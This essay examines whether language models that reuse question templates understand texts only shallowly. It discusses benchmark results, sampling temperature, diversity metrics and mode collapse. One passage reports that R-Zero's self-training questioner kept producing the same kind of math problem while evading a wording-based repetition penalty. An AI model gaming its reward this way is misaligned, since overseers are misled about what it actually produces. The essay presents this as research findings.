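# Repeated question templates in language model output, and whether they show shallow understanding

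## The claim that repeated question templates show shallow understanding

A question template is a fixed wording (the frame) with one or more gaps (slots) that the input fills, as in "What evidence supports the claim that …?" Instruction-tuned language models, which developers train on raw text and then train to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, often reuse templates when they write questions about many different texts. In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) tested how well eleven models could question arguments from real debates. They found that about half the questions from two of the models, the smaller and larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL, followed one of two templates: "How does {speaker} address {related matter}?" or "What evidence does {speaker} provide to support the claim that {claim}?"

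Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also repeatedly generated a question about evidence, mainly "What evidence supports the claim that {claim}?" Calvo Figueras and Agerri give no percentage for Claude.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri cautiously suggest that a broader range of questions "may reflect a deeper comprehension of the texts", while repeated formulaic templates "may suggest a superficial understanding and limited capacity for critical engagement". In the published version, they add an unhedged sentence that is not in the preprint, calling diversity "an important indicator of the model's level of understanding".

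The question has some practical importance because people are building teaching tools that rely on question generation. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a writing tutor in which several generators produce a pool of critical questions about a student's essay and a separate model call picks one. *CRITICS* (2026) outlines a project to promote critical thinking in science education using language models. If a tutor asks every student for evidence because it has not understood their essays, that is a much bigger problem than repetitive wording.

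### The critical-question task

A critical question is one whose answer could weaken an argument in a given text. Suppose someone argues that you don't need sunscreen today because Dr. Smith says nobody needs it in May. One critical question is whether Dr. Smith knows anything about skin care. Theorists of argument have compiled standard lists of such questions for common patterns of argument, called argumentation schemes. The appeal to an expert is one of these schemes.

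In the benchmark each model received one text at a time and had to write three critical questions about it. In one of the texts a speaker says that a certain form of capitalism was not generating sufficient surpluses. Money therefore did not flow into industry, the speaker continues, because industry in the developed world was not making enough. Here are three questions about that text, with the labels they received:

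- "How is 'sufficient surpluses' defined, and how would one measure it?" is **Useful**, meaning that the answer could challenge an argument in the text. On some definitions the surpluses might have been sufficient after all.
- A question about how the speaker defines "the developed world", and whether the distinction is relevant, is **Unhelpful**. It is a valid question, but the argument does not depend on that definition.
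- "Does this argument support Socialist policies?" is **Invalid**, meaning that it cannot challenge any argument in the text. The speaker never mentioned socialist policies.

A question can be labeled Invalid on five grounds: it brings in a new concept, its reasoning is faulty, it is unrelated to the text, it isn't critical of any argument in the text (a reading-comprehension question, for example), or it is general enough to fit any text. The benchmark's prompt to the models also included a warning against questions that fit many texts. "What is the evidence for this?" with nothing added would presumably be Invalid because it is too general.

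The rule against general questions excludes an empty template but allows one filled in with a specific claim from the text. Another of the Useful questions about the capitalism text opens "What evidence is there to support the claim that" and then names the missing surpluses, which matches Claude's template almost word for word. The rule also can't detect repetition, because annotators judge each question against one text, and the template's use in questions about thirty other texts doesn't affect the label.

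The dataset holds 220 texts, averaging 738 characters, from four older collections. They cover the 2016 US presidential debates, related Reddit discussion, the BBC programme Moral Maze and an online discussion of airline policy. The dataset also includes 4,976 labelled reference questions, about 61% of them Useful, 23% Unhelpful and 16% Invalid. Calvo Figueras and Agerri produced these questions partly by prompting a Llama 3 model and partly by filling in templates from argumentation theory. Their use of templates counts slightly against the idea that templates are a bad sign.

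The annotators were journalists and fact-checkers who specialise in misinformation. Calvo Figueras and Agerri measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.19 in the first trial round, 0.26 in the second, and 0.54 in the third, once annotators had to give a reason for rejecting a question. A kappa of 0.54 is moderate agreement, so two professionals could still often disagree about whether a question was useful.

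The researchers compared the models on only the 34 texts they had kept back as a test set. Three questions per text and three runs make 306 questions per model, so the finding about templates rests on a fairly small sample. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025 (the Claude version is from October 2024, the newest OpenAI model from April 2025), so "about half" should not be read as an estimate for the systems people use in late 2026.

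### Where a favourite wording can come from

A model can pick up a preference for one wording at several points in its training. It first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it to imitate example answers. If most of the examples that challenge an argument start by asking for evidence, the model will learn to start that way too. In preference training, people or a model standing in for them compare answers to the same prompt, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely.

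In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For example, *GMTS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses 512 questions per batch and samples 16 answers to each, for a total of 8,192 answers. These training stages overlap, since preference training often uses reinforcement learning, and not every model goes through all of them.

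Then there is the way the software draws an answer from the trained model. At each step the model gives every candidate token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, *T*:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature increases the differences between token scores, and a high one reduces them. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which NVIDIA's *Sampling Control* documentation lists as greedy sampling.

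Lowering the sampling temperature can turn a mild preference for one question template into what looks like a rigid habit, without changing the model's grasp of the text. For example, a model with just two ways to open a question might, at temperature 1, use "What evidence" 60% of the time and "How does" 40% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes 69 to 31, and at 0.1 it becomes 98 to 2.

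Calvo Figueras and Agerri ran nearly every model at its default settings, and defaults differ a lot. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gives developer-suggested temperatures of 1.0 for the reasoning model o3-mini and 0.6 for another, DeepSeek-R1. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) reports that 0.01 is essentially the default in one evaluation toolkit for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model in the same family as the two Qwen models with the templates. nbeerbower's settings file for a model derived from the 7B version, *Dumpling-Qwen2.5-VL-7B / generation_config.json*, allows only the most likely token at each step. This evidence doesn't prove which settings the benchmark's Qwen models used, but they may well have run close to greedy decoding while some of their competitors did not.

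The researchers used the default settings for all models except Google's Gemma 2 family. At temperature 0, the Gemma models gave the same question three times, so the researchers raised the temperature to 0.6. Repeating a whole question is different from reusing a frame across texts, but in this case they treated repetition as a problem they could fix by changing the settings.

### The inference in three premises

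Calvo Figueras and Agerri do not lay their reasoning out as a formal argument. Spelled out, it needs something like this:

1. The output is templated.
2. The templating comes from the model, and not from the prompt or the sampling.
3. A model that understood each text would vary its questions.
4. Therefore the model understands the texts only shallowly.

The claim that the output is templated looks safe for the two Qwen models and likely for Claude. But the benchmark measured diversity only for the models, so it can't show how often a human fact-checker working through the same 34 texts would also have written "What evidence …".

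It is harder to say whether the templating comes from the model. All eleven models received the same prompt, and three were far more repetitive than the rest, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it. The prompt's instructions were to stay specific, introduce no new concepts, suggest no possible answers and avoid asking for the speaker's opinion. Asking for evidence about a claim in the text is one of the easiest ways to follow all of them. Prompts can have this effect. In *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*, Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025) report that one team found its questions became rigid and templated when it added descriptions of argumentation schemes to its prompts. If the Qwen models did run close to greedy, the sampling settings would also explain some of the difference between them and the other models.

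The claim depends mostly on the assumption that understanding would produce varied questions, which the benchmark did not test. Each text went to the model in a separate call, with no record of the questions it had asked about other texts, so it could not detect that it was repeating itself. Any variety had to come from the texts or from chance in the sampling. The assumption therefore amounts to a claim that different arguments call for differently worded questions. Sometimes they do, since an analogy and an appeal to authority have different weak points. But people in debates often make unsupported assertions, and asking for the support is a good question each time.

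The "may" in the original wording does help here, because it means the premise need not hold without exception. For repetition to count as evidence at all, models with a shallow understanding only have to repeat themselves more often than models with a good one. How much it counts depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{repetition} \mid \text{shallow understanding})}{P(\text{repetition} \mid \text{good understanding})}$$

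Someone who starts out thinking shallow understanding is 50% likely should raise that to 91% after seeing the templates if the likelihood ratio is 10. If the ratio is 1.2, they should raise it only to 55%, a change hardly worth measuring. Calvo Figueras and Agerri don't estimate the ratio.

### Weak understanding and limited capacity

The original sentence mentions both "superficial understanding" and "limited capacity for critical engagement." These are different failings, and a model could have either without the other.

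A model with weak understanding has not worked out what the speaker is arguing. In a templated question, this should show in the slot sooner than in the frame, because the model will fill {claim} with a side remark or with something the speaker never said. Calvo Figueras and Agerri provide evidence of this. Claude and the larger Qwen model picked claims for the template substantially better than the smaller Qwen model did, and more of their questions were Useful as a result. Claude had the highest average usefulness score of the eleven models. Claude and both Qwen models relied on a similar frame, so the frame can't explain why the smaller Qwen model did worse.

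Models can also misread a text when they write questions that follow no template. In one debate text, Donald Trump says that the best person in his opponent's campaign is the mainstream media, meaning that the media are on her side. A model asked for examples of how mainstream media had influenced this "best person", as though Trump meant a particular member of her staff. The question is specific to the text but based on a misreading, and the annotators marked it Invalid.

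Limited capacity concerns whether the model could produce other good questions if asked. Three questions at default settings show what a model tends to write first, but they give little indication of what it would write if the prompt asked for ten more or ruled out any question about evidence. *Argument Collapse* (2026) tried something similar with arguments by having newer models write on public debates. When asked for a single natural answer, the models converged on the same points. Prompts that pushed for variety recovered part of the range found in human writing: 45% of the main arguments from a GPT model were then unique, against 65.3% of those that people made in the same debates. So for arguments, at least, the default output understates the variety the models can produce, though prompting for variety does not fully close the gap with people.

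## What counts as a template and how its reuse is measured

One question can repeat another at four levels. The table sets four questions beside "What evidence supports the claim that taxes fell?"

| Second question | What it repeats |
|---|---|
| What evidence supports the claim that taxes fell? | The exact wording |
| What evidence supports the claim that crime rose? | The frame, with a new slot |
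| Which study backs the idea that prices rose? | The sequence of parts of speech |
| Is there any data showing a fall in taxes? | The underlying task |

The question about prices shares no pair of neighbouring words with the original, but both follow the same grammatical pattern: question word, noun, verb, article, noun, "that", noun, past-tense verb. The question in the last row differs from the original even in grammar, yet the same tax figures would answer both.

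The Qwen and Claude templates are repeated frames, but the models may not have been asking for the same thing each time. Answering "What evidence supports the claim that taxes fell?" requires figures, while answering "What evidence supports the claim that the law is unjust?" requires something closer to a moral argument. A model could use one frame on thirty texts and still probe different weaknesses in them. It could also write thirty differently worded questions that all ask for proof of a claim.

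Calvo Figueras and Agerri scored usefulness by meaning, using software to check whether each new question asked for the same information as a labelled reference question, whatever the wording. They scored diversity with two measures that detect only repeated strings.

### Counting distinct word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words. N-gram diversity is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), a comparison of the measures in use, adds up this ratio for sequences of one to four words:

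$$\text{NGD}(D) = \sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams in } D}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams in } D}$$

Here *D* is the whole set of texts, and the maximum score is 4. Calvo Figueras and Agerri describe a single ratio, which could not exceed 1. But their scores go up to 2.77, so they presumably added the four ratios in the same way.

The three questions "What evidence supports the claim that taxes fell / crime rose / wages grew?" each have eight words and therefore seven word pairs, or 21 pairs in total. The questions share the five pairs in the frame, and each slot adds two new ones, so 5 + 6 = 11 of the 21 pairs are different, a score of 0.52. Three questions with no pair in common would score 1.0. Over all four sequence lengths, the templated set scores 2.18 out of 4, counting only sequences that fall inside a question.

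The score of 0.52 depends partly on the length and number of the questions, which have nothing to do with how attached the writer is to the frame. If each of the three questions ran to 30 words, with the same six-word frame and no other overlap, 77 of the 87 word pairs would be different and the score would be 0.89. With a hundred short questions instead of three, each filling the slot with new words, the score would drop from 0.52 to 0.29.

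Repeated runs are a bigger problem. Suppose a model writes three eight-word questions with no word pair in common, then repeats them exactly in two more runs. Pooling the runs gives 21 different pairs out of 63, or 0.33. So a model with no template gets a worse score than the templated set did in a single run. The metric can't distinguish reusing a template across texts from repeating the same answer to the same text.

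This matters for the benchmark because Calvo Figueras and Agerri pooled each model's three runs before measuring diversity. The table gives the scores, and its last column shows the standard deviation of the usefulness score across the three runs, in percentage points, when sentence-similarity software did the matching.

| Model | N-gram diversity | Compression diversity | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
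| GPT-4o | 2.77 | 0.313 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | 2.76 | 0.332 | 6.0 |
| Six other models | 2.41–2.71 | 0.282–0.313 | 2.6–5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.36 | 0.167 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.04 | 0.131 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.97 | 0.123 | 1.4 |

Three identical runs can't score above 4/3, or 1.33. Both Qwen models score below that, and Claude scores barely above it. If the Qwen models had written the same questions in all three runs, each run on its own would have scored between 2.9 and 3.1, which is higher than any pooled score in the table.

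The Qwen runs were not fully identical, because their usefulness scores differed by a point or two. But each run has only 102 questions, so one question is worth about one point. Claude's spread of 0.6 is what you would get if two runs had the same number of useful questions and the third had one more. The same total doesn't prove that the questions were the same. GPT-4o's usefulness score also barely changed between runs, yet it had the highest n-gram diversity.

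Near-duplicate runs could therefore account for some, and possibly most, of the gap between the Qwen models and the rest. Scores for one run per model would show how much, but Calvo Figueras and Agerri don't give them. Their other finding, that half the Qwen questions fit one of two templates, is much safer because copying a set of questions three times doesn't change the share that fits a template. That count is the best evidence that the output is templated, though matching counts for the other nine models would strengthen it.

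Calvo Figueras and Agerri also measured compression diversity on the Useful questions alone. Every model scored slightly higher, because a smaller set has less to repeat, but the Qwen models and Claude still scored lowest, so bad questions don't explain their low scores.

Other word-level measures have the same weakness. Self-repetition, for example, counts how many other texts contain each four-word sequence in a text, which makes it a natural way to find frames. Yet each question has six such matches in the templated set above and ten in the varied set pooled from three identical runs.

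### Compression and text length

A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing strings that have occurred before with short pointers back to them, so repetitive text shrinks more. Compression diversity is

$$\text{compression diversity}(D) = \frac{\text{compressed size of } D}{\text{original size of } D}$$

and a lower value means more repetition. The Qwen score of 0.123 means that gzip reduced the model's questions to about an eighth of their original size.

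Papers define the compression ratio in opposite ways. The equation in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* divides the original size by the compressed size, so a higher ratio means more repetitive text, although a sentence just before the equation reverses the two sizes. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) also divides the original size by the compressed size. Calvo Figueras and Agerri describe their ratio as compressed size divided by original size, and say they take its reciprocal to get a score between 0 and 1. But that ratio is below 1, so its reciprocal would be above 1. Since their published scores all lie between 0 and 1, they must have started with original size divided by compressed size, which makes the scores in their table compression diversity as defined here.

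The two diversity columns in the table are at best weak confirmation of each other, even though they put the same three models at the bottom. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports that compression closely tracks most other n-gram measures, so some agreement is expected. The paper recommends compression largely because it is fast. Comparing every pair of texts in a set of about 50,000 instructions would have taken an estimated 48 to 800 hours, depending on the measure. Compression also has the same problem with pooled runs, because gzip can match text up to about 32,000 characters back. That is roughly 300 questions of 100 characters each, so a duplicate from an earlier run will usually be within reach.

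A long text has more opportunities to repeat words and phrases, so it compresses better than a short one by the same writer. Comparing texts of different lengths can therefore mislead. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* shows this with 500 news articles, which average 452 words, and summaries of them, which average 55. On compression diversity, where a higher score means less repetition, the articles score 0.38 and GPT-4's summaries 0.42, which makes professional journalists look more repetitive than GPT-4. After every text is cut to the length of the shortest version, the articles score 0.441, slightly above GPT-4's 0.437. Summaries written by people score highest, at 0.457.

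Truncation is a crude fix because it discards any repetition that comes late in a text, and adding a model with shorter outputs means recalculating every model's score. The paper recommends reporting text length next to every diversity score. Calvo Figueras and Agerri don't do this for the critical questions, though they mention that the smaller DeepSeek model wrote the longest ones.

Human judgement of diversity has problems too. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cites earlier work in which people asked to rate diversity tended to confuse it with quality.

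### Templates made of parts of speech

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced every word with a tag for its part of speech and searched for tag sequences that recur across a set of texts, which they call syntactic templates. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same sequence of seven tags, although they share only the word "a".

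In practice they took the 100 most frequent tag sequences in each set of texts, for lengths of four to eight tags. Two of their measures are the template rate, which is the share of texts with at least one template, and templates per token, which corrects for length:

$$\text{TR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i \qquad\qquad \text{TPT} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i}$$

*N* is the number of texts, *I* is 1 if a text contains a template and 0 if not, *t* is the number of templates in a text, and *w* is its number of words. Every set of texts has a top 100 patterns, so people's writing also contains templates by definition. The measures show how heavily a writer relies on a small set of patterns.

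The main comparison covers nine models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o, so the results are dated. They still show how much the findings depend on the genre and the choice of measure. Each cell in the table gives the template rate for six-tag templates, then the number of templates per token. For models, the rate is an average and the number of templates per token is a range.

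| Genre | Summaries by people | Source texts | Summaries by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46.4%, 0.040 | 29.3%, 0.001 | about 95%, 0.041–0.151 |
| Medical reviews | 83.3%, 0.049 | 98.5%, 0.021 | 88.3%, 0.011–0.052 |
| News | 36.0%, 0.013 | 98.4%, 0.020 | about 90%, 0.024–0.042 |

In Shaib and colleagues' main comparison, which uses film reviews, about 95% of model outputs contained a template, against 38% of human texts. The 38% is an average of the rates for human summaries and for the reviews they summarized. The human summaries alone are a fairer comparison, and their rate of 46.4% is still far below the models' rate.

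But much of it comes from length. If templates turned up at random at a rate of 0.02 per word, a 50-word text would contain at least one 63% of the time and a 450-word text almost always. In the news row, 98.4% of articles by journalists contain a template, a higher rate than any of the nine models reached, even though every model used more templates per word than the journalists did. In film summaries, GPT-4o, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B used hardly more templates per word than people did (0.041 to 0.043 against 0.040), while the largest Llama models used three to four times as many as people.

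The medical reviews are the most useful comparison for critical questions. They summarize the evidence on a treatment, and they are formulaic whether people or models write them. People and models used templates at similar rates, and seven of the nine models used fewer per word than the human experts. The experts' use of templates doesn't show that they failed to understand the trials. Critical questions, which have standard lists, may well be formulaic in the same way.

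Shaib and colleagues also varied the sampling settings for OLMo-7B, a fully open model. When it summarised film reviews, the template rate was 97.0% with greedy decoding and 97.2% at a temperature of 0.95. Templates per token also hardly changed, staying between 0.039 and 0.043, which suggests that the template rate wasn't steady only because it was near its ceiling. When OLMo wrote with no input, greedy decoding made a very large difference, because without input or random sampling the model produces the same text every time.

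Syntactic templates across different inputs do not seem to depend much on temperature, at least in summarisation. This may not hold for the Qwen questions, because a six-tag pattern is a far looser match than a frame such as "What evidence supports the claim that". A change in temperature could replace the frame without changing the general structure of the sentence.

In the film summaries, templates per token rose with model size, from 0.047 for the smallest Llama 2 model to 0.060 and then 0.123 for the largest. If templates were a sign of weak understanding, you would expect the rate to fall, because larger versions of a model usually understand texts better. But this is only one model family on one task, and the same three models showed no such rise on medical reviews or news.

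### Different words for the same task

Word-level measures can also report variety where there is very little. The clearest evidence comes from R-Zero, a system in which a language model trains itself on mathematics. One copy of the model, the questioner, writes problems, and another copy, the solver, learns from trying to solve them. To keep the problems varied, the system groups the questions in each batch by BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts have in common. It then subtracts a penalty from the questioner's reward:

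$$P(q) = \frac{|C(q)|}{|B|}$$

where |*C*(*q*)| is the number of questions in the same group as question *q*, and |*B*| is the number in the batch.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, randomly sampled 200 questions from the fifth round of R-Zero's training. They had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, sort them by mathematical set-up and by what the question asks for, ignoring differences in wording, notation or numbers. Three types of question made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero's own wording-based method split the largest of these types into 22 groups.

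That largest type must have had at least 40 questions. If the sample were a batch and the system had grouped all 40 as one type, each would have carried a penalty of 0.2. If the system had instead spread them evenly over 22 groups, each penalty would have been less than 0.01, so the questioner could have kept writing the same exercise with almost no penalty. Over the five rounds, the share of questions in the five largest types rose from 17% to 69%.

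Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, independently found the same pattern in R-Zero. During training, the share of new questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%, even though the repetition penalty fell steadily, as if the questions were becoming more varied. Part of the reason is that the penalty only covered the current batch, so a question from a previous round could be repeated without penalty. The rest is what *R-Diverse* calls the surface diversity illusion, in which questions look different but need the same calculation, such as a puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels.

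*R-Diverse* addresses this by having a model translate each problem into a short computer program, with details such as "apples" turned into variables, and comparing the programs. This works for mathematics, but the paper concedes that it may not work in areas that are hard to formalise, which surely include critical questions. A rough equivalent for those would be to sort questions by the weakness they probe, such as a speaker's lack of expertise, a poor analogy or missing evidence. Thirty requests for evidence would then count as one type however they were worded, so getting a model to paraphrase "What evidence supports the claim that …?" would not increase the measured variety.

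The R-Zero questioner was rewarded for questions that looked varied, but the models in the critical-question benchmark were not, so there is no reason to expect as large a gap between the wording and meaning of their questions. A language model also did the sorting in both studies, which could introduce errors. *Questioning the Questions* reduces one source of error by repeating the five-round analysis with the questions in three random orders, but someone still has to decide how similar two questions must be to count as the same.

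### When models look more varied than people

In most of the comparisons so far, human writing was more varied than model writing after controlling for length. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, found the opposite on one measure. They gave 18 recent models 112 everyday writing tasks (emails, essays, workplace chat and social posts) and sampled each model up to ten times per task, for a total of 19,928 texts. They compared these with collections of human writing from before ChatGPT.

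The measure was MTLD, roughly the average number of words before a text's vocabulary becomes repetitive. Every model scored higher than the human collection in every domain, a total of 72 comparisons. In email, the models scored between 107.3 and 149.8, while people scored 101.5.

Some of this is explained by the human texts, which were emails by Enron employees, tweets from around 2009, personal blogs and chat messages from software projects. None of the writers was responding to the SlopBench tasks, and people don't usually polish an email to a colleague. Many of the tweets and chat messages were also too short for MTLD, which needs at least 20 words or word pieces. The email result is harder to dismiss, because the emails compared were similar in length.

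MTLD measures variety within a single text, so it may not detect that a model with a large vocabulary starts every answer the same way. The three templated questions about taxes, crime and wages each have eight words and no repeats, but when the questions are combined, half the words are repeats.

Mistral Large does exactly this. Its vocabulary was about average for the 18 models, but it had by far the worst score for repeated openings. For that score Roongta and colleagues compared the first five words of each model's answers to the same task:

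$$T = 100 \times \frac{\bar{p} - 1/\bar{N}}{1 - 1/\bar{N}}$$

where *p̄* is the average share of answers that start with the most common opening, and *N̄* is the average number of answers per task. Subtracting 1/*N̄* makes the score 0 for a model that never repeats an opening. If seven answers out of ten start the same way, the score is 67. Mistral Large scored 91.2 and the lowest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 24.8.

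The opening score has no human baseline, and it measures repetition across several answers to one task, not across different tasks. It also depends partly on the task. For one follow-up email, 78% of the 18 models' answers began with the same five words. The researchers estimate that differences between tasks account for 39% of the explained variation in repeated openings, and differences between models for the other 61%. They also tested compression as a measure in a pilot, but dropped it because it didn't distinguish between the models. The three researchers work for Slashy, which sells an AI email client, but they have published the prompts, outputs and scoring code.

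Like *SlopBench*, *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) finds more variety in machine text than in human text. It reports an average compression diversity of 0.587 for machine-written texts and 0.541 for human ones. Plain repetition within a single text can be a human trait. One machine-written text in the study, in the voice of a child, repeated a single sentence pattern throughout, about a bunny eating grass and a fox eating the bunny, and it evaded AI detection completely.

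Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, made a better-matched comparison. They gave each model the headline and the first three words of a New York Times article and had it write the opening paragraph, so that people and models were writing about the same events. They then analysed the sentences with a detailed computer grammar of English and measured how evenly each writer used the available constructions, with the Shannon index:

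$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i$$

where *p* is the share of each construction. A writer who used only one construction would score 0, and the score rises as a writer uses more constructions more evenly.

The journalists used a clearly wider range of constructions than every model. However, the older models from 2023, which had no instruction tuning, used a wider range of lexical types than the journalists. Lexical types are the grammar's fine-grained classes of words, such as verbs that take two particular complements. The newer, instruction-tuned models varied much less in lexical types than the older ones. Roongta and colleagues wrongly describe this study as comparing only one generation of models with another. It also has a human baseline, the newspaper paragraphs, which are more suitable for this than old office email.

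These results are compatible because one concerns vocabulary within a text and the other sentence structure across thousands of texts.

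## Mode collapse, and variety within one input versus across inputs

When a model keeps producing the same few outputs, researchers usually call it "mode collapse." The term comes from image generation and now covers several different problems. Most of them concern how varied the output is, which is separate from whether the output depends on the input.

### From image generators to language models

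A mode is a peak in a statistical distribution. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method that trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator classifies images as real or generated. If the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it can turn many different random numbers into the same image, which Goodfellow and colleagues called "the Helvetica scenario".

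*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a guide to these networks, suggests a reason. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by sending every random number to the one image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Once the discriminator learns to reject that image, the generator switches to another, and this cycle can continue without the generator ever covering the full range. Complete collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common. A network might produce many images with the same colours, or many views of one dog. According to *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), the newer name refers to the generator reproducing only some of the many modes in the real data.

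In this original sense, mode collapse means that a model fails to reproduce variety in its training data. The model can still respond to its input. Some of these networks drew pictures from captions, with little variety for any one caption. The tutorial still describes them as useful, because many pictures would suit a caption about a pink bird and the network only needs to draw a few.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI company Conjecture, helped to popularise the term for language models. It defines mode collapse as "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns". Its main example is OpenAI's text-davinci-002, an early instruction-tuned model. When asked "are bugs real?", the model replied almost every time that there is no one answer to this question, often giving individual tokens a probability above 99%. It gave nearly the same reply to "Are AIs real?".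 When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The older davinci model, which had no instruction tuning, spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

The complaint about text-davinci-002 compared its answers with the range a reader would accept, or with the range an earlier model gave, not with its training data. It used only a few of the acceptable answers, or fewer than the earlier model did. The post originally blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but its author later learned that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 in some other way. A 2023 reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, measures mode collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its output. By that measure, it finds more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF.

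Later papers apply the term to other problems. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) uses it for a loss of style, in which stories no longer have distinct authorial voices. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses it for models that favour a narrow set of responses over the wider range of plausible ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* is about systems that keep reaching the same few outcomes when many others are equally good. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings the training goal favours a narrow distribution. If so, a model can collapse because training worked, whereas collapse in image generators is a failure of training.

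People also confuse mode collapse with the deterioration of models trained on AI-generated text, usually called model collapse. The forum post *you are not immune to mode collapse* conflates the two in its history of the term.

The most useful definition for critical questions is the broad one: a model concentrates its outputs on a few of the many acceptable ones.

### Low temperature and fixed style

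Lowering the sampling temperature also concentrates a model's output, but it can't change which token is most likely, because it divides every token's score by the same number. In the random-number test, text-davinci-002's most likely number was different from davinci's, and its whole ranking of the numbers looked unrelated. This is good evidence that training had changed text-davinci-002 in some other way. The post notes that davinci was probably not the model OpenAI started from, but the likelier candidate, code-davinci-002, produced numbers much as davinci did.

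The post also describes raising the temperature. At 1.4 the answer about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it departed from the stock answer. This is weaker evidence than the change in ranking, because a token with a probability of 99% and a single alternative at 1% still has a probability of 96% at a temperature of 1.4 and 92% at 1.9. A model with a very low effective temperature would therefore also give nearly the same answer at 1.4.

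In a more revealing test, the author inserted a sentence partway through the answer saying that some people believe bugs are real because they naively take shadows for substance. The model continued sensibly but ended with exactly the same closing sentence as before. The author found nothing similar in the older model, even at low temperatures.

In another of the post's examples, Riley Goodside inferred ignorance from a template and was probably wrong. Goodside asked GPT-3 to describe what letters look like, got rearrangements of the same rectangles, straight lines and curved lines, and concluded that the model had no idea. The post's author suspected that text-davinci-002 was responsible and gave it a prompt with a few sample descriptions, each using a different approach. It then described letters fairly accurately. This is one informal test of a 2022 model, but the model could evidently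 describe letters better than its repetitive answers suggested.

A fixed style is a different kind of repetition, because it limits the wording but not the content. Suppose a model writes ten questions about one text, each starting "What evidence supports the claim that" and naming a different claim. A count of repeated words would make this look like mode collapse, even though the questions differ in content. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* makes a similar distinction. It measures variety of wording and grammar separately from variety of meaning, and it measures variety of meaning only among outputs good enough to use.

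### Total variety and its two parts

A model's outputs can differ because the inputs differ or because the sampling is random. Kirk and Mediratta partly separated these causes by measuring variety among several outputs for one input and variety among outputs for different inputs. The second measure still mixes the two causes, since a model that ignores its input and answers at random will also give different outputs for different inputs.

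Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use information theory to separate them completely. The starting point is entropy, which is the Shannon index that Gude and colleagues applied to grammar, but with base-2 logarithms, so that it measures variety in bits. A model that chooses evenly among four outputs has an entropy of 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions you would need to find out which one it chose. If *X* is the input and *Z* the output, then

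$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Total variety equals input dependence plus within-input variety. Input dependence, *I*(*X*;*Z*), is the mutual information between input and output, or how much you can learn from an output about which input produced it. Within-input variety, *H*(*Z*|*X*), is the entropy that remains when the model gets the same input repeatedly.

Each part can be high or low, which gives four regimes. Wang and colleagues named these regimes to describe the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but they apply equally well to questions about texts.

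| | High input dependence | Low input dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **High within-input variety** | Diverse reasoning: several different questions about each text, all specific to it | Template collapse: many different questions, any of which could go with any text |
| **Low within-input variety** | Compressed reasoning: one question per text, specific to that text | Low-entropy collapse: the same general question every time |

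"Template collapse" is a confusing name, because template collapse and repeating a template can each occur without the other. The plain-language summary of *RAGEN-2* adds to the confusion by comparing template collapse to a student who memorises a fill-in-the-blank essay and uses it for every question. If the student fills the blanks with the right facts each time, the essays do depend on the questions, so this is compressed reasoning. The term's meaning has also begun to shift. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) uses it for retrieved advice that a model learns to ignore.

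### Frames, slots and bits

A templated question has a frame, *F*, and a slot, *S*. The chain rule of information theory divides its input dependence between them:

$$I(X;F,S) = I(X;F) + I(X;S \mid F)$$

The first term is what you learn about the text from the frame, and the second is what more you learn from the slot once you know the frame.

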